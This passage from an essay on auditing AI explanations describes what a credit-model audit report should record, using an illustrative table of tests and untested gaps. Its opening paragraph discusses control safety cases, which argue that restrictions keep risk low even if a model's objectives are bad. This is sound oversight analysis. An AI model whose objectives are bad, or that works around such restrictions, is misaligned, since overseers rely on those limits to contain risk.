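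A developer can also limit what the model is able to do, which avoids the question of what is inside it. A control safety case argues that the restrictions around a model keep the risk low even if its objectives are bad. Seth and Sankarapu say that many laws require an answer to a different question. But an overseer who can't examine enough of the model to answer that question may still be able to judge whether the restrictions keep the risk low.

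### What an audit report should state

The credit example can show what a useful report looks like. The tests of sex and postcode in the table are additional inventions.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Late payments and inquiries were the principal reasons for refusing this applicant. |
| Tests | We replaced each of the four credit factors, and each pair of them, with the values of an applicant just above the approval line. The score is the log odds of default. |
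| Share covered | Correcting both named factors removes 5.5 of the 9.5 points, or 58%. |
| Factors we checked although the notice did not mention them | Correcting the utilisation alone removes 4 points. Changing sex, and then postcode, in 300 other applications changed no decision. |
| What we did not test | Sex and occupation together; postcode and income together; any later version of the model. |
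| Finding | The claim holds if "principal" means the largest Shapley shares. It fails if "principal" means the corrections that would help most. |

The entry for tests should give the scale of the score, because Lan and colleagues warn that the choice between raw scores and probabilities can change which components look important. In the X-ray audit, for example, the marker swap lowered the positive image's log odds by more than half but reduced the probability only from almost 100% to about 99%. The report should also record who drew up the list of factors and whether they did so before seeing the explanation.

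Lan and colleagues want audits to trace each claim back to the assumptions and experiments behind it. If someone later discovers that the reference profile was unrealistic, readers can see that this casts doubt on the 58% but not on the test on 300 applications. They also want reviewers to be able to add corrections and failed replications after publication, which suits models that their owners keep updating.

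The entry for what the auditor did not test should name specific gaps, such as "We did not change postcode and income together," not a general statement like "Further testing may be advisable," which could appear in any report. The next auditor then knows where to start, and the lender cannot cite the report as proof that the model ignores postcodes.
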